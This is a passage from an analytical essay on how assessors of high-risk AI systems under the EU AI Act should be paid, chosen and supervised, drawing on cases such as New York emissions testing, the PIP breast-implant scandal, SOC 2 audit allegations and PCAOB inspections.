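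A levy would be the easiest to add to a law like the AI Act. Suppose that assessors carry out 300 assessments a year at an average cost of €100,000, and that providers sell €6 billion worth of the systems concerned. A levy of 0.5 per cent of sales would raise the €30 million needed. Small providers would pay little, which would partly solve the problem of fixed compliance costs. But a provider with a sloppy file would no longer pay for the extra work it caused. The authority could deal with that by charging separately for every review after the first.

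Insurers would have good reason to choose strict assessors for stroke software, where a mistake can lead to a large claim, but much less reason for hiring software, whose faults would rarely cost them anything.

Paying assessors from a regulator's budget would break their link with the client most completely. But they would then depend on the regulator, which may also want favourable reports, for instance if its officials have spent years promoting the AI industry. A finance ministry can also cut the budget, and the certificates could look the same even if the assessments got worse. A levy that the law reserves for assessments is better protected against such cuts, so it seems the best of the three options for most high-risk AI. It would still need an authority to assign the work and someone to check it.

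One alternative is for users to pay for assessments, since they are the ones who want to know the truth. Rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings. One common explanation for why they stopped is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The same would happen with a report on a widely used CV sorter, unless the law required every employer that used the tool to help pay for the report.

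### The case for letting clients choose

Clients still pay their assessors in most industries, and the arrangement has real advantages. A manufacturer of stroke software knows which notified bodies understand brain scans and has a strong incentive to find one that can start soon. An official who assigns assessors may know less about their expertise and availability. When assessors are scarce, a bad match could keep a good product off the market for a year.

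Defenders also argue that an assessor's reputation is worth more than any one client. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. S&P also left many of its ratings unchanged when issuers began to pay, which suggests that it protected its reputation where it had less to gain. But 29 per cent of the readings in Gujarat still falsely showed compliance. Reputation keeps assessors honest only if people eventually find out who was wrong, as investors do when a company defaults on its bonds.

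The defenders' best example may be the auditors who tested American companies' financial controls more than necessary in 2004, even though those companies had chosen and paid them. Lawsuits and a new regulator had made *d* × *P* in the inequality so large that the auditors had more to lose by missing a fault than by losing a client. Assessors paid by their clients can therefore be strict if the authorities are likely to catch lenient ones and can penalize them.

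Assessors chosen by their clients are more likely to report truthfully on AI products whose failures come to light. A notified body that wrongly approves stroke software risks a visible failure, so it might stay honest with a client that chose it, if someone also repeats some of its tests. Many of the people affected by face or emotion recognition never learn that the system made a mistake, so there is much less reason to let providers of those systems choose their assessors.

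## Whether competition between assessors lowers quality

When clients choose their own assessor, having more assessors should lower prices and shorten queues, as competition does in most trades. But a client that mainly wants a pass may choose whichever assessor makes passing easiest.

In the earlier example, an assessor had a 60 per cent chance of losing its client over a strict report, so the authorities had to detect more than 15 per cent of false reports to keep it honest. If the client had few other assessors to turn to and that chance fell to 20 per cent, detecting just over 5 per cent would be enough. But competition might also halve the fees. The assessor would then have less to lose, and the threshold would fall to 7.5 per cent even with a 60 per cent chance of losing the client. Lower fees also pay for less testing, however, so the assessor may miss the fault.

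Competition should improve assessments if whoever chooses the assessor would be harmed by a wrong result, as a factory owner who works next to a boiler would be by a missed crack. It can also work if mistakes soon come to light, or if a regulator repeats enough of the measurements. Competition is likely to lower quality if the buyer just wants a certificate, other people bear the risk, and outsiders can't tell a strict assessment from a lenient one.

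Competition doesn't generally make companies dishonest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but only if they faced competition. This discipline depends on customers objecting to the misconduct, but an assessor's customers may benefit from it.

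### Emissions tests in New York

New York State leaves vehicle emissions testing to licensed private stations, mostly garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. They made much more from repairs than from tests, and failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return the next year.

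The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, this small increase corresponds to a pass for about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

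Drivers in busy areas may look after their cars better. One check on this comes from 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make those stations more lenient. Rivals also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

The best evidence of cheating comes from a test rule that was stricter for cars built after 2000. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. Inspectors could accept two incomplete self-checks in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so the trick was easier with the older cars. Each additional competing garage nearby raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a difference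 that is hard to explain without cheating.

New stations reacted to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. Nearly three-quarters of them closed within two years, so they badly needed customers. The same could happen in AI assessment, because a new mandate creates a market full of newcomers.

Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency, since garages choose where to open. They also estimate a modest effect of around 39,000 extra passes in four years. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, suggested that garages fraudulently pass 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should fail. If the same were true here, rivals within two blocks would account for less than a tenth of the false passes. But most drivers can easily go further than two blocks, so a garage with no close rival still has to compete.

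The fixed price may have made things worse by preventing firms from competing on price, which is an honest way to win customers. Lawmakers who set flat fees for AI assessors but let clients choose among them could create the same problem. Gujarat's reform avoided it by assigning auditors to clients as well as fixing their fees.

### A third rating agency

Moody's and S&P dominated American bond ratings until Fitch grew into a serious competitor around 2000. Regulators had long wanted more competition. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's market share between industries and over time to study how the two older agencies responded. As Fitch gained share, the older agencies' ratings rose, matched the bonds' market yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. The worse predictions suggest that quality fell,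 whereas higher ratings alone might have meant that the agencies had previously been too harsh.

Fitch may, however, have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) corrected for such differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government bonds from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The case that competition corrupts ratings is therefore weaker than the original Fitch study suggests, and the effect may depend largely on who enters the market and how closely regulators watch it.

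Even people who rely on an assessment may not want it to be strict. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* points out that investors dislike downgrades of bonds they already own. A hospital that has just bought stroke software would be equally unhappy if the software lost its certificate.

### The hip implant that did not exist

In 2012, reporters working for the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant and tried to get it approved for sale in Europe. They based it on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled over safety problems. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports that they presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. At the time, 78 such bodies certified medical devices.

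The reporters' file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices*. Yet the implant won provisional approval in Slovakia and again in the Czech Republic, as Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* recounts. A representative of one notified body said that it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and its fee depended on whether the product passed. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a visit during the search to an office in Seoul that offered certification for the European market.

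An undercover search like this can't establish how common leniency was among the 78 bodies, but a manufacturer needs only one lenient body. If each body independently had a 5 per cent chance of approving a dangerous product, a manufacturer that applied to 14 in turn would have about an even chance of getting a certificate, and one that applied to all 78 would almost certainly get one. Few firms could afford so many applications, but they can ask around before applying, as the reporters did.

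The EU has since tightened its rules for notified bodies, so the result may not hold today. But where clients can choose their assessor freely, making the average assessor stricter still achieves little if a few lenient ones stay in business.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

Software companies already buy something close to an AI assessment when they commission a SOC 2 report to show customers who want to know whether their data will be safe. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* describes SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports as examinations by certified public accountants. The examinations follow standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. For a SOC 2 report, the accountant compares the company's controls with criteria for security and, if the company wishes, for privacy, confidentiality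 and other matters. A type 1 report covers the controls' design on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. No general law requires these reports, but many large customers won't buy from a supplier without one.

Clients used to gather evidence for the auditor by hand, in dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance software now collects much of it automatically from the client's systems. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* considers this a real improvement, but also reports that dozens of vendors sell such tools and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Accountants never use that word in a SOC 2 examination, which produces an opinion on specific controls.

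Some vendors supply the auditor too. Wolf & Company's *The Hidden Risks of Low-Cost SOC Audits* warns that many low-cost providers charge extra if the client wants an auditor from outside their network. Wolf & Company is a competing audit firm, but the arrangement does give auditors more to lose by being strict. Suppose an auditor gets 200 clients a year from one vendor and earns $5,000 from each. If it holds up one client's report, the vendor may send all 200 elsewhere, costing the auditor $1 million a year.

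The vendor would have little trouble finding a replacement auditor. Rubbinaccio (2026) searched AICPA records on behalf of the software vendor Secureframe and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits (*Who Audits the Auditors?*). The AICPA has complained that some audit firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

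In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a compliance software start-up, of faking the compliance process. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarises the allegations as identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls, and certification by unaccredited firms overseas. The original post, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), also alleges that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for them and told clients they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements.

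Delve disputed the claims and said the reports resembled each other because the industry uses standard templates. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a university's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says Delve later removed from its network audit firms that fell short, offered clients free re-audits and admitted that it "grew too fast". Several clients said they were moving to competitors. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped the company, which had been valued at $300 million. None of this proves the allegations.

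Delve's explanation could account for some of the similarity, since two start-ups that use the same cloud service may well describe their controls in the same words, but they are less likely to have identical evidence that the controls worked. Someone would have to repeat the tests on the clients' systems to settle the matter. If the allegations are true, many buyers accepted worthless reports without noticing, and careful auditors were losing work to careless ones.

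*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has joined with the AI Underwriting Company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). Better criteria would help honest auditors but would not change who picks the auditor.

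### The danger of having only four

Fewer assessors would give clients less room to shop around. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market with high prices may sometimes be preferable to a competitive one with more corruption. Financial audit is a reason for caution. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit nearly all of the largest listed companies in Britain and America. A bank that wants to change auditors may find that one of the other three advises it and another has lent it staff, and these conflicts of interest leave only one candidate.

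Concentration also makes it harder to punish an assessor, because a threat to close a firm deters little if everyone knows that the authorities can't do without it. There were five big audit firms until 2002, when American prosecutors charged one of them, Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, with obstruction of justice. Clients fled and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, but prosecutors agreed to defer the charge in return for $456 million and promises of reform. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three big firms.

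AI assessment could easily become this concentrated, because specialists and test data cost about the same whether an assessor has five clients or fifty. If only two notified bodies could assess emotion recognition systems, suspending one would leave every provider dependent on the other.

In the New York data, the first nearby rival had about three times the average effect on leniency. Each further rival added less, but pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth. If AI assessors behave similarly, a regulator that goes from two or three assessors to five or six would be able to close one, but should expect more leniency from the rest.

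### Shopping for an AI assessor in Europe

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body may generally choose one in any member state, as long as it is designated for that kind of system. The certificate is valid throughout the EU. This helps while assessors are scarce, because a French maker of stroke software can go to a German or Dutch body that has spare capacity. But lax supervision in one country also affects patients in all the others. The country that hosts a popular assessor gains jobs and tax revenue, while most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

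The EU AI Act makes it harder for a provider to try one assessor after another, even in different countries. Under Annex VII, a provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell each other about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

These rules apply only once a provider has applied. Before then, it can still ask ten notified bodies how many days they would need and what evidence they would expect, then apply to the least demanding, with no refusal to report.

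A minimum number of hours per assessment would stop assessors from winning clients by skipping tests. Accreditation rules for quality management audits already tie an audit's length to the number of employees. Since a tiny AI provider can affect millions of people, the minimum for AI would have to depend on the system's use and complexity. Even a good minimum might only shift competition from hours to leniency. New York's vehicle inspection garages all charged the same price and competed on leniency, and an AI assessor could spend its required hours reading procedures instead of testing the system.

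Published refusal rates would help buyers find strict assessors and weak providers find lenient ones. The figures would also be unreliable, because a notified body might assess only 20 AI systems in a year, whereas New York's stations each carried out about 2,450 tests over four years. A body that refused 10 per cent of systems in the long run would still refuse none in about one year out of eight. A strict body might also attract only careful clients and so have little to refuse. Regulators would do better to collect the figures privately, compare bodies that assess similar products, and use the results to decide whose work to repeat.

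Limits on switching can trap a provider with a slow or incompetent assessor, a serious problem when certification takes more than a year. American securities law is less restrictive, requiring a listed company that changes its auditor to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with that disclosure. The AI Act could let providers switch at any time but require the old notified body to pass on its open findings and the new one to explain in writing why it dismissed any of them.

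## Who checks the assessors

Requiring a new notified body to explain why it dismissed an old finding does little good if nobody reads the explanation. Most safeguards on assessors likewise work only if someone reviews what the assessor did, understands it and has the authority to act on it.

### What each check can find

Accreditation mainly tests competence. Staff of the national accreditation body study an assessor's procedures and its employees' qualifications, read some of its files and watch it carry out an assessment. They should notice an assessor that employs nobody who understands machine learning. They are less likely to notice one that can test properly but skips the tests for a valued client, because it is unlikely to skip them while being watched.

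Designation adds a sanction, because a notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's right to issue certificates. But the authority has to learn about bad work from other sources, such as accreditation reports, complaints or accidents.

Inspecting finished assessments is a better source. An inspector who reads the assessor's file can find missing tests and unsupported conclusions, but a well-invented result looks much like a real one. Catching it requires repeating the measurements, as the backchecks in Gujarat did. Suppose a notified body assesses 20 AI systems in a year and falsifies one report. An authority that repeats two assessments chosen at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking the false one. The assessor in the earlier example stayed honest only if the risk was above 15 per cent, so the authority would have to repeat at least four.

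Legal liability can expose an assessor's faults only after someone suffers harm and suspects the assessor. A lawsuit or criminal investigation can then uncover records that no routine inspector would ask for. Publishing results lets buyers, researchers and journalists look for patterns, such as an assessor never refusing a certificate, but it can't reveal a fault that nobody measured.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

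Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, one of the companies that grew out of Germany's boiler inspection associations. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), later set out the facts.

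TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality management system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and, in March 2004, certified the design. The file specified a medical silicone gel from an American supplier, NuSil. But from October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel of its own.

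TÜV's auditors announced their visits, and PIP's employees hid the home-made gel before they arrived. PIP also deleted records of unauthorised gel purchases from its database. The auditors reviewed documents and checked the purchasing department, but they did not test the implants or ask NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

PIP hid other evidence, but it never falsified its records of NuSil purchases. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 the company bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years. TÜV audited PIP in November of that year.

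In March 2010, French health inspectors found that PIP was filling breast implants with an unapproved gel. The company went into liquidation two weeks later. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants were at risk of rupturing early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud.

Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reports that TÜV called the fraud "undetectable". Its lawyers argued that to detect it, the auditors would have had to pick out one gel from PIP's many raw materials, allow for old stock, and compare what remained with the number of implants of the right type. They also said that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers'. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant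 case* (2023) adds that the criminal courts treated the company as a victim of the fraud, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products.

These points are reasonable for most audits, but less so for this one. One call to NuSil would have settled whether a year without orders had an innocent explanation, such as a large stock.

### What the courts required

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law had required of a notified body. In its 2017 *Schmitt* judgment, the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. *Dispositif médical non conforme*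 (Wery, 2017) notes that the manufacturer still carries the main responsibility. Under the judgment, national law governed when patients could claim damages from the notified body.

The ruling gives assessors an incentive to look less closely. If a duty to investigate begins only once there are warning signs, an assessor that finds fewer of them has less duty to investigate. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year because nobody had established that TÜV had such warning signs.

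French courts reversed earlier rulings on TÜV's liability twice. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned that decision two years later, and hundreds of women had to repay their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed the appeal ruling because TÜV had failed to review PIP's raw-material records, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains.

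In a separate case, the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence held that the mismatch between gel and implants was obvious and warranted surprise inspections, which would have exposed the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, a total of about €39 million. The appeal court in Versailles had sided with TÜV a month earlier. A Paris court later held TÜV liable only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

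In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been at fault. The mismatch in records its auditors admitted checking was itself the warning sign, so certifiers have less to gain by not looking. But the judges cancelled the damages award because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. They sent the question of compensation to another court, in Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two other rulings, from 2024, that confirm a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that the circumstances called for.

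Thirteen years after the discovery, the courts had not settled what TÜV owed. The purchase records emerged only because health inspectors had already found the gel. Such liability may make large assessors more careful, but it is a poor way to find fraud.

### The reforms after PIP

In 2013 the European Commission introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority in examining a notified body. This makes it harder for a country to be lenient with an assessor that brings it jobs. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from 78 in 2012 to fewer than 60 within about five years, and the stricter designation process contributed to the later shortage of these bodies.

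The 2017 device rules also require notified bodies to visit every manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, they must test essential parts or materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a manufacturer bought match the number of devices it made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP in 2004.

An AI assessor could make a similar check cheaply. The maker of stroke software could deposit a digital fingerprint of the version that passed, and the notified body could compare it with the version running in a hospital. A mismatch would reveal an unapproved change without anyone having to understand the model. This works less well for software that runs on the maker's servers, because the assessor has to trust the maker to show it the right copy.

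### Andersen and the inspectors who followed

PIP deceived its assessor, but some people at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew that some of Enron's accounting was wrong. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit services. Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

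Before 2002, large American audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report just as Enron was collapsing. Congress concluded that auditors could not police themselves, and in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit listed companies. The SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be certified public accountants. A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers funds the board.

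The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes how the inspections work. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. In 2024, inspectors visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. They choose most of the audits based on risk and some at random, and the firm can't influence the choice. They then read the auditor's working papers and interview the team, concentrating on difficult areas such as revenue.

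If inspectors still see a problem after discussing it, they write it up and the firm may respond. The firm later gets 30 days to contest a draft of the whole report. The published version lists audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) expanded one report in March for this reason.

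A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough work to know whether the accounts were right. Inspectors also do not repeat the audit at the client's offices, so they can miss forged evidence.

### Auditors who left and auditors out of reach

Inspections can improve auditing by driving out bad auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 audit firms with fewer than 100 listed clients each left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). They were more likely than the firms that stayed to have avoided inspections or the earlier peer reviews, or to have done poorly in them. Their former clients were then more likely to get a going-concern warning, which means the auditor doubts that the company can survive another year.

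New auditors may issue more warnings because they are cautious with unfamiliar clients, and the 2002 law changed many things besides inspection. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) offers a better comparison. Many foreign companies list their shares in America, so their auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's at the time, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued going-concern warnings and reported serious control weaknesses more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

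The study compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, so its results suggest that the prospect of inspection changes behaviour. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, and both studies measure what auditors reported more than whether it was correct. The two studies' results are still consistent with those from Gujarat.

### The newest inspection results

The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies rose from 29 per cent in 2020 to 46 per cent in 2023, then fell to 39 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). Since inspectors seek out risky audits, the rate for all audits is probably lower. Smaller firms do much worse than large ones. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66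 per cent of the brokerage audits they checked in 2025.

The newest reports on the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these rates by year of inspection.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
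| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, also attributes the lower rates to real progress.

But the board had changed in the meantime. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it in a budget bill, but the Senate removed the clause. Its chair, Erica Williams, left that July, apparently at the SEC chairman's request, and the board's budget later fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC replaced all but one of the members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, was a career auditor from EY.

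In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the firms improved so much at once. On the earlier trend, the Big Four's rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. The board published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but said nothing about this one. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, while the new ones were dated between 21 May and 22 July. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected, but he calls this speculation.

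There is also evidence on the other side. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, and Ho and Flook report that preliminary findings pointed to better audits in 2025, before the new chairman took office. But a deficiency rate falls if either the audits get better or the inspectors get more lenient. A separate team could find out which happened by reinspecting some of the same files, but the law keeps those files secret.

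The board is now changing what its inspectors look at. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis argued that a small sample of audits says too little about a whole firm, and that inspectors should concentrate on each firm's system of quality control. They would still review files, though the number would change. The Andersen case supports this argument, since the firm's experts had the right answer but its system let the team auditing a client ignore them. The PIP case is a warning against it, because TÜV examined a quality system that looked sound on paper while the factory used something else. The plan could work if inspectors still read enough files to check whether the system works as the firm describes.

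Other decisions suggest less scrutiny. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In its five-year plan, the board promises to detect poor audits faster and aims enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC has yet to approve the 2027 budget, which is about an eighth smaller than the 2025 budget.

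### When the maker's staff do the regulator's work

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has long let aircraft makers' employees carry out checks on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in a unit with this authority. Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers, while an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, on the reading of a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA delegated much of the review to Boeing and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In both crashes that followed, a false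 sensor reading repeatedly triggered the software.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House of Representatives committee, 2020) found that Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (international panel of aviation authorities, 2019) concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control function, to judge it independently, and that the FAA's office at Boeing had too few experienced engineers.

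Delegation can make this shortage worse over time. An engineer who no longer reviews designs loses practice, and a regulator that does little technical work struggles to recruit good engineers. Eventually the regulator may not know which questions it should not delegate. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who does delegated work and forbidding company managers to interfere with that work.

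Boeing's employees answered to the FAA while they did these checks, whereas staff who assess a CV-sorting system under the AI Act's internal control procedure answer only to their employer. Notified bodies are more independent than either group, but a notifying authority that never examines AI systems itself could lose its ability to judge their work in much the same way.

### How the AI Act monitors notified bodies

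The AI Act makes each member state's notifying authority responsible for monitoring the notified bodies it designates. The authority may delegate monitoring to the national accreditation body, and the Act prohibits the authority from selling assessments or advice. The Act's oversight arrangements are less extensive in several respects than those for medical devices or American audits.

| | Medical devices | American audits | AI Act |
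|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the assessor | National authority, with foreign and Commission experts | PCAOB | National authority or accreditation body |
| Review of finished work | A sample of technical file assessments | Every year or every three years | No set amount or interval |
| Unannounced visits to clients | At least every five years | Not required | Not required |
| Sanctions | Loss of designation, national penalties | Fines, loss of registration | Loss of designation, fines |
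| What the public sees | A summary of each authority's monitoring | A report on each inspected firm | A list of notified bodies, and certificates for some biometric systems |

The gaps matter most for biometrics. A notified body that assesses stroke software remains subject to the medical device rules, including joint assessments and surprise visits. One that assesses only emotion recognition has no comparable rules to follow and may announce its Annex VII audits in advance, which could give a provider weeks to prepare for each visit. Accreditation fills part of the gap, since accreditation bodies monitor assessors regularly, but the Act doesn't require accreditation.

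The Act's sanctions look stricter. A notified body that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, an honest report cost the assessor €150,000 on average, so a fine of the full €15 million would deter false reports even if the authorities detected only slightly more than 1 per cent of them. For small and medium-sized firms, however, the lower of the two figures applies. A specialist with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000, so the authorities would have to detect more than half of its false reports to deter them. Fines are therefore a weaker deterrent for the new, small assessors that the market needs than for large ones.

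The Commission can investigate any notified body whose competence is in doubt, and can withdraw its designation if the member state won't act. This power is a useful defence against lenient national authorities. Withdrawal also causes less disruption than closing an audit firm would, because properly issued certificates can stay valid for nine months if another notified body takes over and the authorities confirm that the systems pose no risk.

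Liability is the least certain check on assessors. Notified bodies must carry insurance unless their state accepts liability, but the Act does not give injured people a right to sue them. Victims would have to rely on national law, which led to different outcomes in France and Germany over the same implants. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, but it makes manufacturers and sellers liable, not the bodies that certify their products.

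### An auditor of auditors

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Until the body exists, they want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good the available audits are. They also suggest several grades of accreditation, separate endorsements for specialities, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

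A single specialised inspectorate would fix a weakness in the AI Act, which spreads supervision over many national authorities that may each see only a few AI assessors. It could compare all the assessors and would find it easier to keep experts. But the PCAOB's recent history is a reason not to copy its design too closely. A hostile government could change the board without abolishing it, because the SEC could choose new members and shrink the budget. Fixed, staggered terms and a levy written into law would help protect an AI inspectorate, though a legislature can repeal both.

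A more general objection is that an auditor of auditors needs an auditor too, and so on without end. The extra layers need not cost much, so expense is not the real difficulty. Suppose 300 assessments cost €30 million, a second body repeats a tenth of them, and a third repeats a tenth of those. The second body's work costs €3 million and the third's costs €300,000. If each layer repeats a share *s* of the work below it, the total extra cost never exceeds *s* / (1 − *s*) of the original cost, however many layers there are. In this example, the limit is about 11 per cent.

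However, the layers may all miss the same faults. If three checkers each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the second and third only read the first one's file, all three will miss any fault the file omits. Many officials could have read TÜV's audit reports without learning what was in the implants. Europe's accreditation bodies already evaluate one another, but peers tend to share methods and blind spots, as Deloitte's review of Andersen suggests.

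An extra layer is therefore worth having if it looks at something new, such as the product itself, a supplier's records or patients' later scans. It doesn't have to be official. If an auditor of auditors released its inspection files after five years, with trade secrets removed, researchers could check whether its inspectors had been too lenient.

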